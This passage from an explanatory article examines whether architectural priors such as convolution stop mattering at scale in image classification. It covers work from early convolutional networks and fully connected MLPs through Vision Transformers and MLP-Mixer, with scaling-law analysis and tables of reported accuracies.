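# Does architectural inductive bias stop mattering at scale in image classification?

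## Architectural priors and what it would mean for them to stop mattering

Image classification is the task of sorting images into a fixed set of categories, such as school bus or ladybug. The usual tool has been the convolutional neural network (CNN) since 2012, when it overtook programs built on hand-designed image features. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs match the labels on example images. A CNN's design fixes part of this arithmetic in advance. The network slides small filters over the image, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern worth detecting in one part of the image is worth detecting everywhere else. Researchers use the terms architectural prior and inductive bias for assumptions like these, which are built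 into a network's structure and favour some solutions before training begins.

A network without such assumptions might learn the same regularities from enough examples. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google presented strong evidence for this in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). Their Vision Transformer (ViT) makes much weaker assumptions about images than CNNs do, yet it matched or beat the best CNNs after training on very large datasets. They summarized the result as "large scale training trumps inductive bias". But a ViT still has some structure suited to images, so Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, tested how far the idea goes with the plain multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which has none.

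### A convolution is a restricted MLP layer

An MLP is a stack of fully connected layers. Layer *l* takes a list of numbers x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W⁽ˡ⁾, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each number in the result:

x⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾ x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

Most networks also add a constant to each output, which makes no difference here. A common choice of σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear σ, the stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix. In a plain MLP for images, the first input x⁽⁰⁾ is the entire picture written as one flat list of pixel values. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has three values per pixel, so the list has 3,072 entries, and every unit in the first layer has a separate weight for each of them.

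A convolution fits the same equation with a special matrix. Bachmann and colleagues illustrate this with a 2×2 filter on a 2×3 image that has one value per pixel:

```
image:   x1 x2 x3        filter:   f1 f2
         x4 x5 x6                  f3 f4

W  =   | f1  f2  0   f3  f4  0  |
       | 0   f1  f2  0   f3  f4 |
```

The filter fits onto the image in two places, so the layer has two outputs and the matrix has two rows. The top row computes f1·x1 + f2·x2 + f3·x4 + f4·x5, the filter's response at the left. The bottom row applies the same weights one pixel further right. An unrestricted layer of this size would have twelve free weights. Here, four entries are fixed at zero because their pixels lie outside the filter's window, a restriction called locality. The other eight entries hold only four different numbers, each appearing once per row, which is called weight sharing.

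Because the weights are shared, shifting the input shifts the features by the same amount, a property called translation equivariance. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the bottom output takes the value that the top output had before, because the same four weights multiply the same four pixel values. An unrestricted matrix need not have this property, so a plain MLP that has learned to detect an ear at the left of the frame must learn separately to detect one at the right.

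A locally connected network keeps the zeros but gives each position its own filter, so it has locality without weight sharing. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) describe the relation between CNNs and fully connected networks geometrically. If every setting of a fully connected network's weights is a point in a space, the CNNs form a flat subspace with far fewer dimensions. Every CNN is therefore also an MLP. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) conclude that since a wide enough MLP can compute anything a CNN can, any advantage of the CNN must come from which solution training finds and how many examples it takes to find it. A method's sample complexity is the number of training examples it needs to reach a given error.

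### Weights and arithmetic

In layers of realistic size, the restrictions remove almost all the weights a fully connected (or dense) layer would have. For example, a layer in the middle of a network might have an input and output that are both 32×32 maps with 64 channels, meaning 64 numbers at each position. A 3×3 convolution needs a weight for each combination of filter cell, input channel and output channel, which makes 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864. A fully connected layer joins all 65,536 inputs to all 65,536 outputs, so it needs 65,536² weights, about 4.3 billion, or roughly 116,500 times as many. Locality accounts for a factor of about 114, since each output depends on 576 inputs instead of 65,536. Weight sharing accounts for the remaining factor of 1,024, the number of positions on the map.

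Ignoring the borders, the convolution performs about 37.7 million multiplications per image and the dense layer 4.3 billion, a ratio of 114. This is smaller than the ratio in weights because the convolution uses each weight 1,024 times per image, once at every position, while the dense layer uses each weight once. Locality reduces both the number of weights and the arithmetic, while weight sharing reduces only the number of weights.

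This makes a fair comparison hard to define. A dense layer with the convolution's 36,864 weights could map only 192 inputs to 192 outputs, enough for an 8×8 colour image. A dense layer with the convolution's 37.7 million multiplications could handle the full 32×32 map, but with 6 channels instead of 64, and it would have 1,024 times as many weights as the convolution. Matching the two networks by parameters therefore leaves the MLP with too little capacity, while matching them by compute gives it far more weights to fit on the same images.

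### Why shuffled pixels make no difference to an MLP

Applying the same random rearrangement of pixel positions to every training and test image makes them look like static, but a plain MLP does exactly as well on the rearranged images as on the originals.

Part of the reason is that every MLP that classifies the original pictures has an equally good counterpart for the shuffled ones. If P is the matrix that reorders the flat list of pixels and W is the first layer's matrix, then WPᵀ, which is W with its columns reordered to match, gives the same result on the shuffled image as W gives on the original, because (WPᵀ)(Px) = Wx. Li and colleagues show that if the first-layer weights start as independent draws from one distribution, training on the shuffled pictures is as likely to find the counterpart as training on the originals is to find the first MLP. Reordering the columns doesn't change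 the distribution of the starting weights. Each training step then changes a pixel's weights according to that pixel's value and the current error, wherever the pixel sits in the list, so the reordering carries through each step and, by induction, the whole run. The argument holds for the common training algorithms, including stochastic gradient descent and Adam. For plain gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights, it extends beyond shuffles to any rotation of the space of pixel values.

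A CNN has no such indifference, since after the shuffle its small windows cover pixels that have nothing to do with each other.

The symmetry is a property of the network and the training algorithm, and doesn't cover what people do to the images first. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of images, such as crops, flips and blends, whose labels are known. Cropping and flipping make sense only on a two-dimensional grid, so someone who crops the pictures before flattening them gives the MLP knowledge about images through the data. Bachmann and colleagues accordingly describe augmentation as an indirect inductive bias. Training an MLP this way introduces priors even though its wiring has none.

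### What Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers keep

Two designs fall between the CNN and the plain MLP. Both work on patches, small squares of pixels that the network treats as single units, or tokens. A ViT typically cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. One shared matrix turns the 768 values in each patch into a vector, and the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks where the patch came from. Self-attention layers then alternate with small MLPs. Self-attention combines information from every other patch into each patch's vector, weighted according to the patches' contents. Each MLP processes every patch separately, with the same weights. As Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, the position embeddings start out with no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

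Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) went further in *MLP-Mixer*, replacing self-attention with a second MLP. The patches form a table with one row per patch and one column per channel. A channel-mixing MLP runs along each row, with the same weights for every patch, and a token-mixing MLP runs down each column, with the same weights for every channel. The network has a good deal more built-in structure than a plain MLP, because it cuts the image into patches and shares weights among them. Tolstikhin and colleagues note that it is, in the extreme case, "a very special CNN".

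| Architecture | Locality | Weight sharing across positions | Translation equivariance | Effect of one fixed shuffle of all pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | In every convolutional layer | In every convolutional layer | Yes, apart from borders and downsampling | Filters cover unrelated pixels |
| Vision Transformer | Only in the cutting of patches | In every layer, patch by patch | No | Patches contain unrelated pixels |
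| MLP-Mixer | Only in the cutting of patches | In the patch projection and the channel-mixing MLPs | No | Patches contain unrelated pixels |
| Plain MLP | None | None | No | None |

Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, credit the ViT with "location equivariance", while Bachmann and colleagues write that it lacks translation equivariance. These are different properties. Nguyen and colleagues mean that the ViT applies the same weights at every location, which is true. But its features do not simply shift when the picture does. If the picture moves by a few pixels, the contents of each patch change, and even if it moves by exactly one patch, the position embeddings stay where they were. Nguyen and colleagues also list a prior that the table leaves out, the spatial hierarchy of a typical CNN, whose later layers work on coarser and coarser maps.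 The standard ViT and Mixer both lack it.

Even the plain MLP has some inductive bias. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that stacking layers encourages it to build complicated features out of simpler ones. But it makes no assumptions specific to images.

### The datasets and the labels

Most of the experiments use a few image collections whose sizes span nearly five orders of magnitude. The smallest, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each have 50,000 training images of 32×32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet, also called ImageNet-1k, has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Its parent collection, ImageNet-21k, has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. Many researchers use the cleaned version from *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021), which drops classes with fewer than 500 images, leaving 12,358,688 images in 11,221 classes.

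The largest collections are private to Google. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) describes JFT-300M, which has 300 million images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm assigned the labels from web signals and user feedback, and about 20% of them are wrong; a typical error is confusing tortoises with tortoiseshell glasses. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) uses JFT-3B, which has nearly 3 billion images and about 30,000 labels. A JFT-4B appears in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023). Outside researchers cannot repeat experiments on any of these collections, including the experiments behind the strongest claims about scale.

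Researchers use the big collections mainly to pre-train networks, and seldom as tests. They then fine-tune the pre-trained network, meaning they continue training it briefly on the smaller dataset they care about. A variant that takes less compute freezes the pre-trained network and trains only a single linear layer on top. The two procedures give different accuracies for the same network, so their results are not directly comparable.

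The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's highest-scoring class matches the label. ImageNet's labels are often wrong or arbitrary, since each image has only one label even when it shows a desk, a monitor and a keyboard. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) reassessed the validation labels. They collected candidate labels from six models, kept the original label wherever all six agreed with it, and had five people judge the candidates for each of the remaining 24,889 images. The resulting ReaL ("reassessed labels") set has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and excludes the 3,163 images left with no label. A prediction counts as correct under ReaL if it matches any of the image's labels.

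Beyer and colleagues also found that good models had learned the quirks of the old labels. Most photographs of a desktop computer also show a monitor and a keyboard, so in that class a model picking at random among the correct answers would match the old label about 30% of the time. Two of the strongest models matched it 71% of the time.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set again and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They found more than one valid class in a third of the images and no valid class in 3.8%, yet top-1 accuracy on the 2012 labels is still the most commonly reported figure. Their new labels raised the score of EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, by 1.16 points and that of EVA-02, a Transformer, by 0.05, which narrowed the gap between the two from 4.3 points to 3.2. Differences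 of a point or so between leading architectures therefore deserve little weight. Bad labels cannot explain the plain MLP's deficit on ImageNet, which runs to tens of points.

### Four meanings of "stops mattering"

Error tends to fall with scale in a regular way, and a fitted formula for the fall is called a scaling law. Bachmann and colleagues use this one:

E(C) = a(b + C)^(−α) + E∞

Here E is the test error and C is the compute spent on training. They calculate C as the arithmetic for one pass of one image through the network, times three to cover the backward pass that adjusts the weights, times the number of images, times the number of passes over the dataset. The scaling exponent α sets how fast the error falls, and a sets how high the curve sits. E∞ is the irreducible error, which the formula predicts would remain with unlimited compute. Zhai and colleagues, who fitted the same form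 to ViTs, add E∞ to a pure power law because the error of their largest models did not head towards zero, and the shift b because a network with almost no compute can still be right sometimes by guessing the most common class.

Subtracting E∞ leaves the reducible error. Once C is large enough for b not to matter, the logarithm of the reducible error is log a − α log C, so the curve is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes. The same form works with the number of images or parameters in place of compute, each with its own exponent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local descriptions of data, since the slope can differ from one range to another. E∞ is also an extrapolation, and a different estimate of it bends the line and changes the fitted exponent.

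The claim that inductive bias stops mattering at scale may mean any of four things, and the formula shows that they are barely related.

People who say architectural priors stop mattering may mean that the accuracy gap narrows. This is easy to satisfy, because the gap can narrow while the ratio of reducible errors stays the same. Suppose a CNN has 20 points of reducible error and an MLP has 30, with the same error floor and the same scaling exponent of 0.35. Ten times the compute reduces these to about 8.9 and 13.4 points. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 4.5, but the MLP still has 1.5 times the CNN's reducible error. If reducible error is plotted against compute, the two curves converge on linear axes but are parallel lines on logarithmic ones.

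A stronger claim is that the gap closes, meaning that the network without the prior becomes just as accurate at some achievable scale. Under the formula, this requires that network to have a steeper exponent or a lower floor. If the exponents and floors are equal, the gap keeps shrinking but never vanishes, although it may become too small to detect with the available labels. If the MLP has the higher floor, no amount of compute will close the gap. Because floors are extrapolated, the convincing evidence is a pair of trained networks, one with the prior and one without, that have the same measured error.

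Closing the gap may also take far more compute than using the prior would have, so whether the gap closes at equal compute is a separate question. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) quantify this for language models with the compute-equivalent gain. If the better method needs one eighth of the compute to reach the same performance, its gain is 8. They treat the gain as a function of compute because it can change with scale. When they compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word after another, the Transformers' gain more than tripled between an easier performance target and a harder one. For most of the smaller improvements they tested, the gain hardly changed.

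The remaining claim, that the exponents are equal, goes back to *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), a study of how error falls as the training set grows. In that study, better architectures lowered the whole curve but left its steepness unchanged. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) reports a similar result, in which the exponent depended clearly on the dataset and much less on the architecture, which mainly moved the curve up or down. Equal exponents imply that architecture still matters at scale. If two networks share an exponent and a floor but one has a larger a, that network remains worse at equal compute, and matching the other takes the same multiple of the other's compute at every scale.

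That multiple can be small or very large, depending on the exponent α. Suppose the MLP's reducible error is 1.5 times the CNN's at the same compute. To catch up, it must multiply its compute by 1.5^(1/α), which is about 3 at α = 0.35 and about 29 at α = 0.12. Both exponents come from the fits that Bachmann and colleagues made to plain MLPs, so both are plausible. The flatter the curve, the more compute a fixed head start saves, because each further reduction in error requires more.

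Small differences in the exponent also matter, but only over large increases in budget. If the MLP's exponent were 0.05 higher than the CNN's, the same 1.5-fold handicap would disappear after both budgets had grown about 3,300-fold. That is three and a half orders of magnitude, while Zhai and colleagues saw a clean power law over a little more than two orders of magnitude of compute. A difference in exponents large enough to eventually erase the handicap could therefore be very hard to detect in any one experiment.

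## Fully connected networks on small image sets, 2015 to 2020

The argument for building structure into image classifiers long predates the large datasets that later put it in doubt. At the end of the 1980s, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues trained an early convolutional network to read ZIP codes from US mail, described in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. They argued that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have "far too many parameters to be able to generalize correctly". Their network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters, because many connections shared a weight. It learned from fewer than 10,000 digits and misread 3.4% of the test set.

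They reported no comparison with a fully connected network, but Martin and Pittman presented one at the same conference, in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*. They trained networks on between 100 and 35,200 digits from bank checks. A fully connected network with 62,210 parameters did almost as well as one with local, shared weights and 4,857 parameters, which had a small advantage only when training data was scarce. Martin and Pittman advised developers to focus on collecting data before refining architectures. But the digits were already cut out and scaled to a standard size, so the networks didn't have to recognize a digit wherever it appeared, which is a large part of what weight sharing is for.

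Plain MLPs went on to do very well on digits. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) describes one that misclassified only 35 of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The paper credits constant small distortions of the training images, which meant that the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Photographs were much harder, since a dog in CIFAR-10 can face either way against any background. By 2015 the best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a method that ignored the order of the pixels was 63.9%, compared with about 88% for a decent convolutional network.

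### Making dense layers easier to train

Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015), in *How far can we go without convolution*, attributed part of this gap to a shortage of data for each weight. In a network whose nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero, many units output zero for most images. When a unit outputs zero, no error signal passes through it, so the weights leading into it don't change. If a unit outputs zero for 80% of the training images, its incoming weights are trained on only the other 20%. Convolutional networks have the same problem, but they use each filter weight at every position, which gives each weight several thousand times as many examples in the lower layers.

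Their first remedy was the linear bottleneck, a narrow layer without a nonlinear function, placed between two wide layers that have one. A typical network had 4,000 ordinary units, then 1,000 linear units, then 4,000 ordinary units again. Two matrices in a row are equivalent to a single matrix W = W₂W₁, so the extra layer doesn't let the network compute anything new. But it changes how the network learns. If a training step changes the two matrices by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, their product changes by

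ΔW = ΔW₂W₁ + W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁

Even when many entries of ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are zero, multiplying them by full matrices spreads the change over many more weights of the equivalent single layer. The bottleneck also cuts the number of weights between the two wide layers from 16 million to 8 million.

The second remedy was to pre-train each layer as an auto-encoder, which learns without labels to reconstruct its own input. Lin and colleagues used auto-encoders whose hidden units have no bias, the constant that most networks add to each unit's input. Units usually become sparse by learning strongly negative biases, which distort what the layer represents. The researchers replaced the biases with a fixed threshold during pre-training and removed the threshold before fine-tuning.

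The network reached 56.84% on CIFAR-10 with the bottleneck alone and 65.7% with auto-encoder pre-training added. A deeper version reached 69.62% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. None of these networks used the order of the pixels. Lin and colleagues then dropped that restriction and flipped, rotated and shifted the training images. With this augmentation and dropout, the shallower network rose from 65.7% to 78.62%, a bigger gain than pre-training had brought. The MLP was now about 10 points behind a well-trained convolutional network, but some of the progress came from people's knowledge that shifting or mirroring an image doesn't change what it shows.

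### Imitating a convolutional teacher

The remaining gap might have arisen because MLPs of practical size could not represent a good classifier, or because training on the labels failed to find one that they could represent. Distillation, which trains a student network to copy a teacher network's outputs, offered a way to investigate. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013), Ba and Caruana had found that shallow networks could match some deep ones by copying them, but did worse when trained on the original labels. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016), Urban, Geras and colleagues tested whether copying could also make up for a lack of convolution.

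They first trained 129 deep convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and combined 16 of them into a teacher with 93.8% test accuracy. They ran the teacher on a large stock of augmented images and saved its ten raw scores, or logits, for each image. The students then learned to reproduce these scores by minimizing the average squared difference:

L(W) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖g(xₜ; W) − zₜ‖²

Here zₜ is the teacher's list of scores for image xₜ, g(xₜ; W) is the student's list, and T is the number of images. The scores contain more information than a label. For example, they can show that a cat looks a little like a dog and nothing like a truck. An automated search tuned the learning rate, layer widths and other settings separately for each type and size of student, so that poorly chosen settings couldn't explain a poor result.

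| Student network (CIFAR-10 accuracy, %) | 1M weights | 3.16M | 10M | 31.6M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 2 hidden layers | 66.2 | 70.9 | 73.4 | 74.3 |
| MLP, 5 hidden layers | 66.4 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

"Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?" concludes that they do. The smallest student with a single convolutional layer beat the largest MLP by 10 points. Each time the two-layer MLP was made about three times larger, it improved by less, first by 4.7 points, then 2.5, then 0.9. MLPs with four or five hidden layers did worse than those with two or three.

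Urban and colleagues established only that better training targets alone couldn't close the gap at these sizes. They gave all the students the same budgets of weights, which favours convolution. Lin and colleagues had already reached 78.62% without a teacher, so 74.3% wasn't the limit for MLPs. Urban and colleagues acknowledged that result and pointed out that it relied on stronger augmentation than theirs.

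### Starting out as a convolutional network

Every CNN can be written as a fully connected network, so there are fully connected networks that classify CIFAR-10 as well as a CNN does. D'Ascoli and colleagues used this fact to find out when during training the convolutional constraints help.

They trained a small CNN with three convolutional layers for 150 epochs, or passes over the training set, without augmentation, and saved copies along the way. They then converted each copy into an equivalent dense network by writing out every convolution as a full matrix. Each dense network initially computed the same function as the copy it came from. They trained it for another 100 epochs, during which every matrix entry could change independently, including the zeros.

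The CNN reached about 72%. A dense network of the same shape, trained from the usual random start, reached only 55% to 57.5% (the paper gives both figures). A dense network converted from the CNN at epoch 0, before any training, reached 62.5%. It had inherited only a pattern of zeros and repeated random numbers, so some of the benefit of convolution comes from starting in the right region of weight space. The proof that shuffling pixels makes no difference to MLPs doesn't cover this network, because its starting weights contain a prior even though its wiring doesn't.

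Switching around epoch 20 worked best, and the converted network ended up more accurate than the fully trained CNN. Copies converted near the end of the CNN's training barely changed afterwards and matched its accuracy. The constraints therefore helped mostly early in training, by steering it towards solutions that generalize well. After that, the network no longer needed them and even improved slightly without them.

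The gain over the CNN may partly come from the converted networks' lower learning rate, since lowering the rate often improves accuracy by itself. The CNN trained at a constant rate of 0.1 and the converted networks at 0.01. But d'Ascoli and colleagues found the same pattern with Adam, which adapts its step sizes, and with a larger CNN on CIFAR-100. The ordinary dense network also trained at 0.01, so the comparison with it doesn't have this problem.

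The converted networks also stayed nearly convolutional. d'Ascoli and colleagues measured the size of a set of weights as the square root of the sum of their squares, then divided the size of the weights outside the filter windows by the size of all the weights. The ratio never exceeded 8% in the converted networks, compared with about 97% in the ordinary dense one. The few changes outside the windows formed faint silhouettes of objects, which were useless alone but improved accuracy when combined with the convolutional filters. Training reached these successful dense networks only by starting from a CNN.

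### Learning local connections with β-LASSO

Other researchers tried to get training to discover the structure without starting from a CNN. In *Convolution by Evolution* (2016), Fernando, Banarse and colleagues used evolution and learning together to compress the 157,684 weights of a dense auto-encoder into about 200 parameters, and the resulting weights approximated a convolution. However, that network reconstructed images rather than classifying them. In *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity* (2017), Mocanu and colleagues started with sparse random connections and rewired them during training, and their MLP reached 74.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

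In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) first measured which part of convolution contributed most to accuracy. He built a shallow CNN with one convolutional layer and two dense layers, then removed weight sharing, then locality, which left a plain MLP with 256 million weights. After 4,000 epochs, the three networks scored 87.05%, 85.86% and 78.63% on CIFAR-10. Removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by about 1 point, and removing locality lowered it by another 7. In a deeper version with eight convolutional layers, the scores were 89.79%, 86.07% and 63.62%, so the extra depth raised the CNN's accuracy by about 3 points and lowered the MLP's by 15.

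A fully connected layer is local if the right entries in its weight matrix are zero, so Neyshabur looked for a way to make training produce zeros. He also had a theoretical reason, a bound he proved on the gap between training and test error. The bound depends mainly on the number of non-zero weights and only logarithmically on the initial number of weights, so it implies that a huge network that ends up sparse can generalize almost like a small one.

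His algorithm, β-LASSO, adapts LASSO, an older statistical method that penalizes the absolute size of each weight. It repeats three steps for each batch of images:

1. Compute the gradient ∇f(θ), which gives the effect of a small change in each weight θ on the error.
2. Update the weights with θ ← θ − η(∇f(θ) + λ·sign(θ)), where η is the learning rate. The λ term pulls every non-zero weight towards zero by the same amount, whatever its size.
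3. Set every weight with an absolute value below βλ to exactly zero.

Neyshabur used β = 50 and an initial learning rate of 0.1, and tried several values of λ, including 0.00001. With these settings, the pull moves a weight by 0.000001 per step, and the cut-off is 0.0005. A weight at zero can return only if a single step carries it past the cut-off, which takes a gradient of at least 0.005. Removed connections become harder to restore as the learning rate falls during training, because the required gradient rises.

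These steps don't use the positions of pixels, yet the surviving weights in the first layer clustered in small neighbourhoods. Ordinary training of the same MLP produced filters that covered the whole image. The new filters also skipped many pixels inside their neighbourhoods, presumably because adjacent pixels are so similar that a second one adds little information. The first layer had roughly 118 million weights, and fewer of them remained non-zero than the roughly 9 million in the locally connected version.

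| Network and training (test accuracy, %) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow CNN, ordinary training | 87.05 | 62.51 | 93.38 |
| Locally connected, ordinary training | 85.86 | 62.03 | 93.98 |
| MLP, ordinary training | 78.63 | 51.43 | 91.80 |
| MLP, β-LASSO | 85.19 | 59.56 | 94.07 |

On SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, the MLP slightly outperformed the shallow CNN. On CIFAR-10, it closed more than three quarters of the gap. Both the penalty and the cut-off mattered, since the CIFAR-10 score was 82.45% with β = 0.

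These were records for fully connected networks, but the CNN in the table is a weak baseline, with only one convolutional layer. The best single CNN that Urban and colleagues had trained four years earlier scored 92.78% on CIFAR-10, so the MLP still made about twice as many errors. Neyshabur compared his results to those of the best CNNs of 2013. He emphasizes that β-LASSO does not depend on pixel order, but he trained all his networks on augmented images, so part of the MLP's score may come from the augmentation.

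### The missing experiments on large datasets

Neyshabur's method was hard to extend to larger images. His software stored and multiplied the zeros like any other weights, so the sparse network saved neither memory nor computation. The number of weights in the MLP's first layer also grows with the fourth power of the image's width. Going from 32×32 pixels to the 224×224 common for ImageNet would multiply that number by 2,401, to over 280 billion.

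Nobody had properly tested the effect of more data. The CIFAR sets are small, and none of the four main studies measured how the gap between MLPs and CNNs changed as the number of images grew, as Martin and Pittman had done with digits. Urban and colleagues said they were running some experiments on ImageNet but thought the chances of success "slim". In 2023, Bachmann and colleagues could still find no published result for a plain MLP trained on ImageNet, and they knew of no earlier test of how well a pre-trained MLP transfers to other datasets. Their own MLPs, pre-trained on 12 million images, beat all earlier MLP scores on CIFAR.

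## Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer on hundreds of millions of images, 2020 to 2021

In 2020 and 2021, Google researchers pre-trained Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers on datasets of 1.28 million to 300 million images and compared them with convolutional networks. The convolutional networks were ahead with little data but lost their lead as the data grew. The Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer both have more structure than a plain MLP, which nobody had yet tested at this scale.

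### From patches to a prediction

Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the Transformer, a network designed for machine translation, and changed as little of it as possible. Their ViT multiplies each of the N patches xᵢ by the shared matrix E and adds the learned position vectors, E_pos:

z₀ = [t; x₁E; x₂E; …; x_N E] + E_pos

The extra vector t, the class token, contains nothing from the image at first. It collects information from the patches on its way through the layers, and the final classifier uses only this vector. Each layer updates the whole table of vectors twice:

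z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

LN stands for layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. Attention is the only step in which patches exchange information. Three learned matrices turn each patch's vector into a query, a key and a value. With these as the rows of Q, K and V, and with d as the length of a query, the step computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

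Row i of QKᵀ holds the dot products of patch i's query with every key, so a large entry means a good match. Softmax turns the row into positive weights that add up to 1, and patch i receives the weighted average of all the values. Each layer does this several times in parallel with different matrices. ViT-Base has 86 million parameters, ViT-Large 307 million and ViT-Huge 632 million. The number in a name such as ViT-L/16 is the width of a patch in pixels.

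After training, a convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image, and it covers only a small neighbourhood. Attention computes new weights for each image, and even in the first layer a patch in one corner can draw on a patch in the opposite corner. Apart from the patches and their shared weights, the only prior Dosovitskiy and colleagues acknowledge is in how they adapt the position vectors for fine-tuning. They fine-tune at a higher resolution, which produces more patches than there are position vectors, so they interpolate the missing vectors on the two-dimensional grid.

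Building more knowledge of the image layout into the model did not improve accuracy. In a test with five labelled images per class, a ViT-B/16 with ordinary position vectors scored 64.2% on ImageNet. Versions with vectors designed to encode two-dimensional or relative positions scored 64.0%. A version with no position vectors, which treats the image as an unordered set of patches, still scored 61.4%.

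### Where Transformers overtook ResNets

The main convolutional baseline was BiT (Big Transfer), a group of large ResNets, which are CNNs whose blocks add their output to their input. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained ViTs on three datasets and fine-tuned them on ImageNet:

| Pre-training data (ImageNet accuracy, %) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.28 million images | 77.91 | 76.53 | – |
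| ImageNet-21k, 14 million | 83.97 | 85.15 | 85.13 |
| JFT-300M, 300 million | 84.15 | 87.12 | 88.04 |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the larger ViT did worse than the smaller one, and the ResNets beat both. With larger datasets, the ViTs overtook the ResNets. Extra data helped big networks much more than small ones. Moving from ImageNet-21k to JFT-300M raised the Base model's accuracy by 0.2 points and the Huge model's by 2.9.

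With still higher resolution and averaged weights, ViT-H/14 reached 88.55%, against 87.54% for the best BiT network, also pre-trained on JFT-300M. This is the main result behind the statement that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". The small lead of 1.01 points shrank to 0.18 on the corrected ReaL labels, and by early 2021 a newer convolutional network, NFNet-F4+, had reached 89.2% after pre-training on the same dataset.

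In a second series of experiments, Dosovitskiy and colleagues located the crossover more closely by pre-training networks on random subsets of JFT with 9, 30 and 90 million images, as well as on the full set. They used the same settings throughout and added no regularization (techniques that discourage a network from memorizing its training set). ViT-B/32, which runs slightly faster than ResNet50, did much worse than ResNet50 after training on 9 million images but better after training on 90 million or more. ViT-L/16 and a larger ResNet showed the same pattern. So under this training recipe, the Transformers needed between 9 and 90 million images to make up for the missing priors.

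ViT-H/14 also took about a quarter as much computing time to train as the best BiT network, but the two were trained with different optimizers and schedules. For a fairer comparison, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained 18 networks on JFT-300M with the same optimizer. The ViTs needed a half to a quarter as much compute as the ResNets to reach the same average accuracy on five datasets. Some of the networks were hybrids, in which a ViT takes a ResNet's feature map as input instead of raw image patches. In the table, an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

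| Network | Pre-training compute (exaFLOPs) | ImageNet (%) | ReaL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 50 | 77.54 | 84.56 |
| ViT-B/32 | 55 | 80.73 | 86.27 |
| Hybrid, ResNet50 + ViT-B/32 | 106 | 84.90 | 89.15 |
| ViT-B/16 | 224 | 84.15 | 88.85 |
| ResNet152x2 | 563 | 84.97 | 89.69 |
| ViT-L/16, 7 epochs | 783 | 86.30 | 89.43 |
| ViT-L/16, 14 epochs | 1,567 | 87.12 | 89.99 |
| Hybrid, ResNet50 + ViT-L/16, 14 epochs | 1,668 | 87.12 | 89.76 |
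| ResNet200x3, 14 epochs | 3,306 | 87.22 | 90.15 |

On ImageNet's original labels, ViT-L/16 came within 0.1 points of the largest ResNet's accuracy with less than half the compute. On the ReaL labels, however, ResNet152x2 beat the seven-epoch ViT-L/16 while using less compute, so part of the Transformers' efficiency advantage on ImageNet depended on the original labels.

Comparing ViTs with hybrids isolates the value of a prior better than comparing them with ResNets, because a hybrid is a ViT with convolution added. The small hybrid beat ViT-B/16 with less than half the compute. The large hybrid and the plain ViT-L/16 tied at 87.12% with nearly the same compute. All these networks trained on the same 300 million images, so the advantage of convolution disappeared here as the networks and their compute grew, without any increase in data.

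### How far MLP-Mixer is from a plain MLP

The ViT had shown that a competitive network could do without convolution, and Tolstikhin and colleagues then removed attention as well. Each Mixer layer updates first the columns and then the rows of its table X, which has a row for each of the S patches and a column for each of the C channels:

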